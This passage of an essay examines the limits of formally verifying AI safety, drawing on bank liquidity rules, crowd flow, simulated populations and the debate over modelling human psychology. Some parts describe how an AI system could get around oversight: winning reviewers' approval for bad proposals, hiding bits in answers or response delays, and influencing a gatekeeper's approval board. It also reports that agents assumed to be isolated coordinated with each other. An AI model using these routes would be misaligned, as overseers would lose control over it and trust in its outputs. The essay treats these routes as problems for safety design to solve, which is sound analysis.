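Limited computing power is another obstacle. If A predicts B by running B's whole program, A needs more time than B. B can't also predict A this way, because B would then need more time than A. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, which is impossible for two equally powerful agents that are part of each other's environment.

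They solve this with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask it whether some program *T*, given input *x*, will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. *T* may also consult the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about its own effects. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer false. The definition avoids this by constraining the oracle's answer only when *p* is above or below the true probability. When the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program randomises, as Holmes did. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

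Agents with access to such an oracle can hold beliefs over a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to those beliefs. Their beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth about one another. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this holds even when the environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses the method to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. These results do not contradict Foster and Young, who draw payoffs from a continuous range, where almost every number is uncomputable.

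No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one of them is *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. The guesses also take a lot of computation. At step *k*, the program works with tables of answers to the first *k* questions, with each answer rounded to a multiple of 1/2^*k*. At step ten, there are about 10³⁰ possible tables.

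A second limitation, more important for safety, arises when the agents also have to learn how their environment works. A Bayesian agent may then avoid risky actions and so never find out that it was wrong about them. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. This leads to near-equilibrium play in the long run. But the agent learns by trying actions, and in the environments that cause the problem, a single wrong action can do permanent damage.

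### Rice's theorem

If the other agent is a program, a verifier can analyze its code instead of watching it play, but this has a limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever send a forbidden command. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* with its output suppressed and sends the command if *P* finishes. We could then use the checker on the new program to determine whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

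The theorem is about all programs at once, but engineers verify particular programs, which they can write in a style that is easy to check. The theorem also allows a checker that outputs either "safe" or "unknown", and a cautious designer can reject every program marked "unknown", including some harmless ones. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every state, but 300 bits of memory already have about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

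AI agents fall on both sides of this line. A neural network with known weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it is certain to finish, and the main obstacle is the network's size. If an agent can write and run its own code, the verifier must again deal with arbitrary programs. The designer can prevent this by limiting the code's running time and placing a small verified program between the agent and anything that matters, like the software that screens agents' proposals in Zhong and Zhu's work.

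### Bounding an equal without predicting it

These results all concern forecasts of what another agent will do. A proof over a behavioural envelope makes no such forecast, because it covers every behaviour in the set. Foster and Young's proof relies on a similar guarantee, that each player can secure a payoff of about zero by flipping a coin, however badly he forecasts. Likewise, if Holmes cares only about not being caught, he can flip a fair coin, and Moriarty will catch him at most half the time, however clever Moriarty is and however well he knows Holmes.

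A 50 per cent chance of death is a poor guarantee. Holmes can't improve it by reasoning better, but having more stations to choose from would help. If the train stops at 20 stations and he picks one at random, his chance of being caught falls to 5 per cent. This assumes that Moriarty can wait at only one station. If he has men at ten of them, the chance is 50 per cent again. The verifier therefore needs a limit on how many stations Moriarty can cover, but no model of his thinking.

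The same approach can work for an AI agent as capable as the system in the proof. If the agent can send only one of three commands at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and a verifier can check them all without modelling why the agent would choose any of them. A more intelligent agent would have the same sequences to choose from. But the limit has to hold in practice. An agent that can open a second account, or get another program to act for it, has more sequences available than the verifier checked.

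The limit also loses much of its value if one of the three commands sends a message to a person. The outcome then depends on her response, and an agent that predicts her better than the designer does could choose the wording most likely to take her outside her envelope. To keep the proof, the designer can restrict the messages to a few fixed texts and test how people respond to each, or cap what the person can do after reading one.

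## Relying on the regular behaviour of large groups

A bank can't know which customers will withdraw their money next month, but it can often forecast quite well what share of them will. A safety proof can use such a forecast when harm depends on a total, such as the money leaving a bank or the number of people reaching a door. The proof then requires a limit on the total, not a prediction of what each person will do. How tight the limit can be depends on how independently people act.

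### What averaging removes

Suppose each of *n* depositors withdraws with probability *p*. The variance of one depositor's choice is σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), and the correlation *r* between two depositors measures how much more often they withdraw together than chance would produce. To find the variance of the share who withdraw, we add *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², then divide by *n*²:

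variance of the share = σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't. The table gives the standard deviation of the share, in percentage points, when *p* is 5 per cent.

| Depositors | Independent | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.2 |

With a correlation of 0.01 between depositors, one withdrawal raises the chance that another depositor withdraws only from 5 to just under 6 per cent. But the fraction of 10,000 such depositors who withdraw varies about as much as it would among 99 independent depositors, and however large the group, it never varies less than it would among 100 independent ones.

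Even a slight correlation between depositors' decisions greatly weakens the bound a verifier can prove. For *n* independent depositors, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share who withdraw exceeds the expected share *p* by *t* or more to exp(−2*nt*²). With 10,000 depositors and *p* at 5 per cent, the chance that 8 per cent or more withdraw is therefore below one in 65 million. If the verifier knows only that the correlation *r* between any two depositors' decisions is 0.01, the strongest bound that follows from the variance is about 35 per cent.

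Even an exact value of *r* doesn't determine how bad the worst months are. Suppose that each depositor has a 2.8 per cent chance of withdrawing in half of all months and a 7.2 per cent chance in the other half. The average is 5 per cent and *r* is 0.01. Now suppose that the chance is 4.9 per cent in almost every month, but 85 per cent in one month out of 1,350. The average and *r* are the same as before. A bank with enough cash for 10 per cent of its deposits is safe in the first case. In the second it fails about once in 112 years, and depositors would probably appear to act independently in decades of records.

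The formula also assumes that all deposits are the same size. If ten depositors hold 40 per cent of the money in equal parts and 9,990 share the rest, the standard deviation is 2.8 points even when all of them act independently, about the same as for a bank with 62 equal depositors.

### An assumed rate of withdrawal

Bank regulators have turned a forecast of group behaviour into a rule. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2013) introduced the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), which national regulators then wrote into their own rules:

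LCR = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio should normally be at least 100 per cent. The assets are those a bank can quickly turn into cash with little loss, such as government bonds. Outflows are calculated by assuming that a fixed share of each type of deposit leaves. The Basel Committee sets a minimum of 3 per cent for the most stable household deposits, and national regulators can require more. The figure for uninsured company deposits is 40 per cent. Suppose a bank has £70 billion of insured household deposits, with an assumed outflow of 5 per cent, and £30 billion of uninsured company deposits. It would need £15.5 billion of liquid assets, ignoring its other cash flows.

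These percentages are the behavioural envelope of the rule. A bank that meets the ratio can pay everyone for 30 days if withdrawals stay inside the envelope and it can sell its assets in time. Assuming that customers withdraw every deposit would be sound, but the bank would then have to hold liquid assets against all of them and could hardly lend.

*Keep calm, but watch the outliers*, by Fascione, Oosterhek and colleagues, examines monthly reports from 110 large euro-area banks between 2016 and 2024. For all but one type of deposit, more than 90 per cent of net outflows were smaller than the rule assumes. The exception was insured operational deposits, which companies keep for purposes such as payments. During the pandemic, their average outflows were three times the assumed rate, possibly because banks had misclassified some accounts.

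The banks that failed in this period were very different. One lost 97 per cent of its stable household deposits within a month, against an assumed 5 per cent. Fascione and colleagues conclude that such runs are rare events that the rule was never meant to cover, and that it doesn't need far-reaching changes. They acknowledge that their data contain no system-wide crisis, and that monthly net figures can hide larger withdrawals within a month. The 90 per cent figure is good evidence about ordinary months, but weak evidence about whether many banks could lose their deposits at once.

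### Silicon Valley Bank

On 10 March 2023 the Californian authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on mismanagement by the bank and weak supervision, including its own. It also pointed to the bank's concentrated business and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

The Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024) puts actual and expected withdrawals at 85 per cent of the bank's deposits over two days. The bank's managers expected some of these withdrawals on 10 March, but the closure prevented them. The rule assumes that at most 40 per cent of ordinary company deposits will be withdrawn over 30 days.

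The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The Federal Reserve explains that a 2018 law and the rules that followed it exempted banks in SVB's category unless they had a weighted average of at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding. SVB reached that threshold in December 2022 and would have had to meet a reduced version of the LCR, with assumed outflows cut to 70 per cent, from late 2023. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, SVB would have passed the reduced test in each of its last twelve months, with a ratio of about 102 per cent, but failed the full test every time. In February 2023 its full ratio would have been 82.6 per cent, about $14 billion short of the requirement.

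Those two numbers imply that the full rule assumed net outflows of about $80 billion. SVB had roughly $165 billion of deposits by then, so losing 85 per cent would have meant outflows of about $140 billion. A bank that exactly met the full rule would have had enough liquid assets to cover little more than half of that. This comparison may understate the rule's effect, because a bank that had to publish its ratio every quarter might have operated differently and never faced the run. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

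SVB's depositors ran similar businesses, had similar worries and followed the same news. Fascione and colleagues note that depositors seem to coordinate their withdrawals more when they are similar and connected. But the outflow assumed under the Basel framework depends on the type of deposit, not on how alike the depositors are. Two banks with the same amount of uninsured company deposits are assigned the same outflow, even if one has customers in a hundred industries and the other in one. Supervisors monitor concentration separately.

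Credit Suisse, which *was* subject to the rule, lost about 25 per cent of its deposits in a week that month. The envelope covered depositors but not the bank's trading partners, whose behaviour also increased its need for cash. Other banks delayed their payments to it and clearing houses demanded more money in advance, while Credit Suisse kept paying on time so as not to alarm anyone. The Basel Committee estimates that these extra needs were almost as large as all the net outflows that the LCR assumed for the bank's main operating company.

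#### What regulators concluded

The Basel Committee found that withdrawals at the failed US banks far exceeded the assumed rates in size and speed. It wrote that the episode "calls into question" those rates, but also reported the opposing view that the standards are adequate and need better enforcement. It did not propose new rates. The annex to its report says that the standards can't cover every stress event, because higher rates would leave banks with less to lend. The annex suggests placing more emphasis on how the rule gives banks and authorities time to act.

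In the United States, the debate has moved to how banks raise cash in a run. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the liquidity coverage ratio to count some of what a bank could borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility. He said large banks now keep 25 per cent of their balance sheets in safe assets, up from about 10 per cent before the 2008 crisis, and that this reduces lending. Ni (2026), in *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*, quotes Travis Hill, who chairs the federal deposit insurer, making a similar case. Hill said SVB's failure proved banks can't always sell securities fast enough, but acknowledged that nobody has solved the stigma of borrowing from the window. Bautzer (2026) described the change as imminent on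 14 October 2026, in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*.

A liquidity ratio that counts what a bank could borrow from the discount window relies less on a forecast of depositors and more on a fallback, like the emergency manoeuvre that Pek's car always keeps ready. The fallback has to work when the bank needs it, and SVB wasn't prepared to borrow from the central bank in time. A ratio that counted its theoretical borrowing capacity would therefore have overstated its safety. Bessent suggested that regulators could base each bank's allowance on how much it had used the window, which would at least reward banks for testing it.

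A bank could also limit how much money can leave in a day, and the limit would hold even if all its depositors acted together. The Basel Committee notes that some banks have introduced limits on online transfers to prevent fraud, and that these might slow a run. But depositors who expect a limit have a reason to withdraw their money before it takes effect, so the limit could start a run earlier.

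### Doors and kettles

Some group regularities are much more dependable because a physical limit applies to the total. When a crowd leaves through a door, people can't get through faster than their bodies and walking speed allow. Fire engineers often use this formula for walking speed on level ground, where *D* is the number of people per square metre:

speed = 1.4 × (1 − 0.266*D*) metres per second

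Multiplying speed by density gives the number of people who pass each second per metre of width. This flow peaks at about 1.3 people a second, or 79 a minute, when *D* is 1.9. The British *Guide to Safety at Sports Grounds* uses a similar figure of 82 a minute for level exits. Since the limit doesn't depend on who is in the crowd or what they want, designers can work out how wide the exits must be without modelling anyone's decisions.

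The same formula can also be used to tell when it is close to failing. Flow falls as the crowd gets denser, and at 3.8 people per square metre the formula gives a speed of zero. Real crowds can pack more tightly than that, and then people at the back may keep pushing while those at the front can't move.

The choice of exit is far less regular. Suppose a hall has 400 people and four doors, each a metre wide. At 82 people a minute per door, everyone is out in 73 seconds if they divide evenly, but it takes nearly five minutes if they all use one door. In the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed a hundred people, most people headed for the main entrance, and within two minutes a crush had blocked it. A sound design therefore needs exits that suffice even when people divide unevenly between them.

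A single home's electricity demand jumps whenever someone boils a kettle, but the total for a million homes is smooth, so a grid doesn't need enough power stations to run every appliance at once. This averaging fails when something prompts many people to use power at the same moment. After England lost a World Cup semi-final on penalties in 1990, British demand rose by about 2,800 megawatts, equivalent to a million kettles. The operators coped because they study television schedules and had prepared for a surge. They needed to predict when many homes would make tea, but not which ones.

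Averaging also fails after a long power cut. Fridges and heaters normally switch on at different times, but when power returns most of them start together, and demand can be several times its usual level. Engineers therefore often restore supply in stages. A policy can also disrupt a smooth total, just as it can disrupt the patterns that Lucas warned governments not to rely on. If a supplier offers cheap electricity from midnight and a million electric cars start charging at 7 kilowatts each, demand rises by 7,000 megawatts at once.

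### Simulated populations

Researchers have begun to use language models to simulate groups, which might let a modeller study a bank run or an evacuation that has never happened. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, arranged two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered as that person. On a standard social survey, the simulated people matched the real answers 69 per cent of the time. The real participants matched their own answers 81 per cent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers report a relative accuracy of 85 per cent. The simulation also reproduced the results of four of five experiments, the same four that the human participants did.

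Later tests have been less favourable. In 2025 Peng, Gui and colleagues compared people's answers with those of their simulated "digital twins" on 164 measures from 19 studies. The correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture differences between people, but didn't much improve their estimates of the group average. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

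The missing variation is the most serious fault for a safety proof. If answers followed a bell curve and the simulated standard deviation were 20% too small, attitudes at least three standard deviations from the average would be about 15 times rarer in the simulation than in reality. People with such attitudes may be the first to run for the exit or empty their bank accounts. Newer models may do better, but surveys and the psychology experiments used to train Centaur contain too little rare behaviour to show whether they do.

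A simulation can also get correlation wrong. If the software generates each simulated depositor separately, none of them hears that a neighbour has withdrawn, so no bank run can start. The modeller can let the agents exchange messages, but then needs evidence that rumours spread among them as they do among people. Neither study tested this, because the participants answered alone.

The simulated people also share one model, and therefore its mistakes. If the model's withdrawal rate is 3 per cent when the true rate is 5, simulating 10,000 depositors gives an estimate near 3 per cent, with a sampling error of about 0.2 points. Simulating a million reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the estimate. A modeller who reports only the sampling error will therefore claim far more certainty than the simulation supports, even if the model predicts individual choices well.

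### Many copies of one AI system

Copies of an AI system that act in the real world can have the same problem. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an assistant, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing something harmful in any given hour. If the copies fail independently, an average of one fails per hour, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same hour is about one in nine million. If the failures instead come from something that affects all the copies at once, such as a misleading news report or a faulty update, all 1,000 fail together about once every six weeks. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so testing copies one at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

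Copies of the same assistant can give different answers, because the software usually picks words partly at random, but they are still not independent. If a rumour about a bank raises the chance from 5 to 90 per cent that each copy will move its owner's savings, about 90 per cent of the savings will move even if each copy makes a separate random choice. Bank customers who delegate their accounts to the same assistant could therefore be far more correlated than SVB's depositors were, and the assistants could act within seconds. If the correlation *r* between depositors is 0.5, the average behaviour of 10,000 of them varies about as much as that of two independent depositors.

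Using different models should help, but perhaps less than a designer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of test questions. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when built by different companies. Multiplying two models' error rates therefore understates the risk that both are wrong, as it did for an AI system and its human reviewer.

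Agents can also coordinate directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents assumed to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together.

Designers can lower the correlation between copies by updating them in stages, so that a bad update reaches only a few at first. This doesn't help with a trigger that all versions share, but a limit on the total does. If a bank lets all the assistants together make at most 50 transfers an hour above £10,000, and no single transfer above £100,000, they can move at most £5 million an hour in such transfers, whether they act independently or as one. The bank would also have to cap the total of smaller transfers, since the assistants could otherwise split the money. On a busy payday, these limits would delay honest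 customers too.

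## Whether a model of social life can be conservative

A bank can cap what its AI assistants transfer because software can count the money. An AI adviser's effects can't be totalled this way, because the adviser acts by changing what people believe or decide, and any harm comes from what they do next. A proof that an adviser is safe therefore needs a model of how people respond to words, and researchers disagree about whether such a model can be both sound and useful.

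### One question to an adviser

Suppose a woman with a fever asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can take. The usual adult limit is eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. She hasn't mentioned that she is also taking a cold remedy, which contains paracetamol.

Let *R*(*m*) be the set of things she might do after receiving message *m*. A worst-case verifier passes *m* only if every response in *R*(*m*) is harmless. As with the child and the microwave earlier, if *R*(*m*) contains everything she is physically able to do, every message fails and so does silence, because she could swallow the whole packet either way. If the designer counts only harm that follows a message, silence passes but every message still fails, so the guarantee is vacuous.

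To let an answer through, the modeller has to remove some responses from the set. What passes then depends on which ones go:

| What the adviser does | She may do anything | She follows advice and answers questions correctly | She follows advice but may forget the cold remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the eight-tablet limit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Asks about other medicines, then advises | Fails | Passes | Fails |
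| Tells her not to take the tablets | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The last two columns are claims about psychology. Both are plausible for most people, but some people take an extra dose when the first one doesn't help, and no physical law rules that out. The chance that she does something outside the chosen column is part of δ, and it may depend on the exact wording of the message. A chatbot constantly writes new messages, so there are no records of how people respond to most of them.

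### The dispute over psychology

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a sound model needs correct bounds, not exact predictions. Her example responds to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argued that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body over years. Ammann replies that a verifier could instead check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Because this test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

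This works because a virus has to enter a cell to cause an infection. Nobody has found a similar bottleneck for persuasion. A message can do harm through fear, misplaced trust or a misread number, and these routes share only the message itself.

Dickson thinks the problem is general, because the most serious AI threats all eventually involve people, and he doesn't see how anyone could give strong guarantees about them without precise models of human bodies and minds. A commenter under Ammann's post, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology and a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting it. This is hard for her to answer because she recommends the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to, since they could exploit human psychology. The commenter suggested that she might mean that nobody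 should build such systems, or that people should use them only for tasks where a verifier can prove an answer correct and unique. In the second case, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain.

In the same thread, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to the need for guarantees about near-future AI when asked why it matters. He called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. In his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he had said he would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking whether each one is a real problem. He does want formal verification as part of a wider portfolio. Another commenter replied that the research was less than two years old and that funded projects would test it.

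Ammann partly concedes the commenter's point. She writes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individuals, unless large numbers smooth those actions out. She also doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The two sides still disagree about how much useful work can avoid the problem.

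In a comment under the post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a *gatekeeper*, a small program that checks a proof before it lets an AI system's output affect anything. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the gatekeeper would allow only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. The verifier would then need no theory of what DNA does to people, but safety would depend on the board choosing well. An AI system that advises the board, or writes papers its members read, can influence the list without attacking the gatekeeper.

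Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the model can't leave people out. Engineers trust a device when they have a theory of it simple enough to reason with and tests that support the theory. No such theory exists for large neural networks, so their safety has to come from an outer layer that can veto their outputs. That layer has to forecast the consequences of an output, and many harmful consequences are social. A neural network in a computer game, for example, is safe only if it doesn't lead players into addictive or harmful behaviour, which a model of physics would never detect.

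Worden is right about what the model has to cover, but his own standard makes it very hard to build. In one of his examples, a program multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows only that it gets those 120 right. Likewise, a list of how people reacted to past messages doesn't show how they will react to a new one from the adviser. Worden wants the model written in symbolic form or as ordinary software, so that people can prove things about it, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. If both are right, the layer he wants can use only a loose model of people, and will therefore reject most useful advice.

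### Influence beyond the human range

A model that limits people's responses to what skilled human persuaders, such as professional canvassers, can achieve would already set the limit too low for some AI systems. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to a good cause isn't harmful, though, and an average doesn't show how far the most easily influenced people will go.

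Suppose canvassers persuade 2 per cent of the people they approach, and a cautious modeller assumes that no adviser will persuade more than twice that share, 4 per cent. A system three times as effective as the canvassers persuades 6 per cent, so a proof that relies on the 4 per cent limit no longer applies.

The system's own search for effective messages makes this worse. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful but wrongly cleared by the model of readers. A system that considers a million messages will find about 100 of these. If it looks for the message with the strongest effect on the reader, and harmful messages tend to have strong effects, it may choose one of those 100 far more often than chance. A test on randomly chosen messages therefore can't measure the error rate among the messages the system sends, which is the rate that matters.

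### Keeping people out of the system's model

Some researchers would prefer AI systems to know as little as possible about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), partly because a system with a good model of people can undermine audits of its behaviour. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's proposals are bad and reviewers approve all the good ones. If the reviewers also approve 5 per cent of the bad ones, about 0.6 per cent of approved proposals are bad. A system that has learned what reviewers like might get 60 per cent of its bad proposals approved, which would raise that share to about 6 per cent.

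One objection is that many useful tasks, such as teaching or medical advice, require knowledge of people. Another is that a system can acquire this knowledge without anyone intending it. A language model trained on what people write will learn a lot about how they think, and removing that knowledge afterwards would be difficult.

This proposal is compatible with Worden's, because Worden's is about the layer that does the checking and this one is about the system being checked. A designer could try to give the checker a model of people and keep one out of the system, but keeping it out isn't possible if the system is a large language model.

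### Answers too short to manipulate

A designer can limit what a system says even if nobody can limit how people respond to it. Ammann suggests having the verifier prove that an answer is both correct and the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in a yes or no.

A system asked to factor 8,051 has no room to hide a message in its answer if it must list the smaller prime first, because 83 × 97 is the only pair of primes with that product. If 1,000 delivery schedules meet a specification, however, the choice among them can carry about 10 bits. An engineering design with 1,000 free yes-or-no details can carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary computer text. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits where it is too hard to prove that only one answer meets the specification.

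Another commenter under the post turned this into the sound model of psychology that the first commenter had asked for. The model assumes that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than *N* bits, so if each use reveals at most one bit, nobody may use the system more than *N* times. The commenter listed several problems. A system could leak more through how long it takes to answer, and if users can tell 16 delays apart, the delay can carry four more bits per answer. A thousand bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand over a year, so *N* would have to depend on the time period. Nobody yet knows a good value for *N*.

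A more basic problem is that bits don't measure consequences. If a general has decided to attack when the system answers "yes", a one-bit answer can start a war. Limiting the bits limits the system's freedom to steer people, which is valuable against a deceptive system. But the harm a correct answer can do still depends on what the person asking plans to do with it, so the verifier needs to know those plans. The limit also applies to each person separately, so a system that sends 100 bits to each of a million people has sent 100 million bits to a society whose members talk to each other.

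The paracetamol example has no single correct answer to prove. The proposal works best for mathematics, software and some kinds of design, where people can state precisely what they want.

### Rules about what the system may say

A specification can also set rules for the system's conduct and ignore what people do afterwards, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for driving. An AI adviser might be required to quote only approved doses, never claim to be human and never state anything false. Software can check some of these rules from the text alone, without a model of the reader.

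A system can follow a rule against false statements and still manipulate people. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of the doctors who read that 90 per cent of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84 per cent chose surgery, compared with 50 per cent of those who read that 10 per cent die in the first month. The two statements describe the same fact. A system that picked the wording to favour one treatment would change the choice of about a third of the doctors without saying anything false.

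Even if the designer required both wordings, the system could still mislead by leaving out a side effect or by choosing which option to describe first, and each new rule would deal only with a trick that somebody had already noticed. Conduct rules are useful because an auditor can enforce them, but they guarantee only the conduct. Whether good conduct leads to good outcomes again depends on how readers respond.

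### Comparing advice with no advice

People harm themselves without any advice, so it may be fairer to require that the adviser doesn't make things worse. In Pearl's notation, which separates causing something from merely observing it, the requirement is:

P(harm | do(advise)) ≤ P(harm | do(stay silent))

Records can't settle this directly. If the adviser refuses the most dangerous questions, the people it answers are at lower risk than those it refuses, so its answers will look safer than they are. The comparison needs a causal model of people or a randomised trial. Suppose the true rate of harm is 20 in 10,000 without advice and 5 in 10,000 with it. A trial with about 8,700 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing that advice adds no more than one case in a million would take about 25 billion people in each group if the true rates were equal.

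An average can also hide harm to some people behind benefits to others. The five people harmed after receiving advice might all have been fine without it, and a doctor who harmed five patients could not excuse herself by pointing to 20 others who benefited. The baseline can also change, because people who get used to asking the adviser may stop asking a pharmacist. A day without the adviser would then be more dangerous than it was before the adviser was built.

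Still, the paracetamol example favours this specification over a worst-case one. An adviser that cuts harm by three quarters is worth having, but a worst-case verifier would reject it. The evidence for the reduction is statistical, though, and has to come from people similar to those who will use the system.

### Conversations as games

Bajcsy and Fisac propose treating the human and the AI as players in one safety game, like the Hamilton-Jacobi games described earlier. The state has to include the conversation so far. In the paracetamol example, a filter that checks one message at a time could only block the eight-tablet answer. A game solver can find the better plan of asking about other medicines first and basing the advice on the reply.

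The plan works only if she answers correctly, so the result still depends on which replies the modeller allows. Letting her say and do anything makes the guarantee vacuous again. It is more realistic to assume that she wants to stay safe but can forget things, and since she and the adviser both want her to be well, there is little reason to model her as an enemy. But a burglar who asks how to disable an alarm may write exactly what a forgetful homeowner would write, and the filter must then either help both or refuse both.

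The number of possible conversations is a further obstacle. With only ten possible messages and ten possible replies in each exchange, five exchanges allow 10 billion conversations, and real language allows vastly more. A solver therefore has to use approximations, and somebody has to bound the errors they introduce.

#### Shorter proofs

A shorter time horizon makes the game smaller. Ammann describes black-box simplex, which resembles Pek's use of fail-safe trajectories. The verifier only has to prove that, a couple of steps ahead, a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety.

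For an adviser, a couple of steps might be two messages, but a message can have effects after the conversation ends. Someone who moves her pension on a chatbot's advice may discover the mistake in 20 years. The trusted controller can stop the chatbot from talking, but it can't make her forget what she has read. Proofs that cover only a few steps are more useful when she can undo the decision. British shoppers, for example, can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. If an adviser recommends only such purchases, the buyer can reverse a mistake as long as she notices it in time. Monitoring software can help with that, but it only detects what she types and buys, and she may believe something for weeks before she acts on it.

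### Law and procedure as envelopes

Institutions make behaviour more regular than psychology alone would. A civil servant has forms to fill in, a judge has to give reasons, and a company's accounts have to follow a standard. A modeller could therefore use an institution's rules as the behavioural envelope, as Pek used the Vienna Convention to shrink the reachable sets of other drivers.

How often people break rules varies widely. Michalski and Drozdowski examined European radar recordings and found that in 41 per cent of collision advisories, pilots fell short of the response the proof assumed, although their own lives were at stake. Tax records give a more useful comparison, because one body of law covers very different situations. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that, for 2014 to 2016, taxpayers misreported about 1 per cent of income such as wages, which employers report to the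 government and withhold tax from, and about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reported.

The modeller learns little from a law's existence and much more from how it is enforced. An envelope that assumes honest tax returns is nearly right for employees' wages and badly wrong for cash businesses. The regularity in wage reporting comes from employers' payroll systems, which a verifier could examine.

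Some legal rules work even better, because an act that breaks them has no legal effect. In England, a buyer of registered land doesn't become its legal owner until the Land Registry records the transfer. If a specification is only about who legally owns a house, the model can ignore every sale that the registry hasn't recorded, however many people sign false papers. The rule doesn't protect the buyer, who can still hand her savings to a fraudster who never owned the house. A clever system might also deceive the people who work at the registry.

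Procedures can add time to respond, whereas proofs about cars and robots had to rely on fractions of a second. If a council must publish each planning decision three weeks before it takes effect, opponents have three weeks to find a mistake, though they may not look for one. Neighbours may read the decisions closely if the council publishes ten a month, but if an AI system helps it publish a thousand, most will probably go unread.

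The rules can also change. A system that drafts legislation or advises a regulator can affect the limits that its own proof relies on. A designer could keep the system out of any process that sets those limits, but that will be hard if thousands of officials use it for advice.

### Work that mostly avoids the problem

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI based on the same architecture of world model, specification and verifier. According to Ammann's post, one part of it funds researchers to develop a modelling language that can express both probabilities and nondeterminism. The programme's planning document describes the hope of making it safe to use the full potential of superhuman AI agents in under 15 years. An intermediate target was for safeguarded systems to deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic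 value that unconstrained AI could produce. This target is the closest thing to an answer for the commenter who asked how much valuable work would remain, but it is not an estimate.

Ammann expects the approach to suit electricity grids, supply chains and the management of research and development. She also lists verified hardware, bug-free software, water supplies, transport and the screening of DNA orders. Her reasons are that scientists understand these domains well enough to model them and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate them. She thinks securing such systems would also make it harder for criminals or rogue AI systems to cause large-scale harm.

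All of these domains still involve people. Supply chains depend on drivers who may strike and shops that may hoard, and a verified program has users who can give away their passwords. Electricity demand is easier to model, because the total demand of a million households is more predictable than the demand of one. If a grid controller only adjusts generators and switches lines, a verifier can treat demand as a range with a safety margin. But a controller that may also set prices directly influences what households do, so the verifier needs a limit on how much they will respond to prices that no one has charged before.
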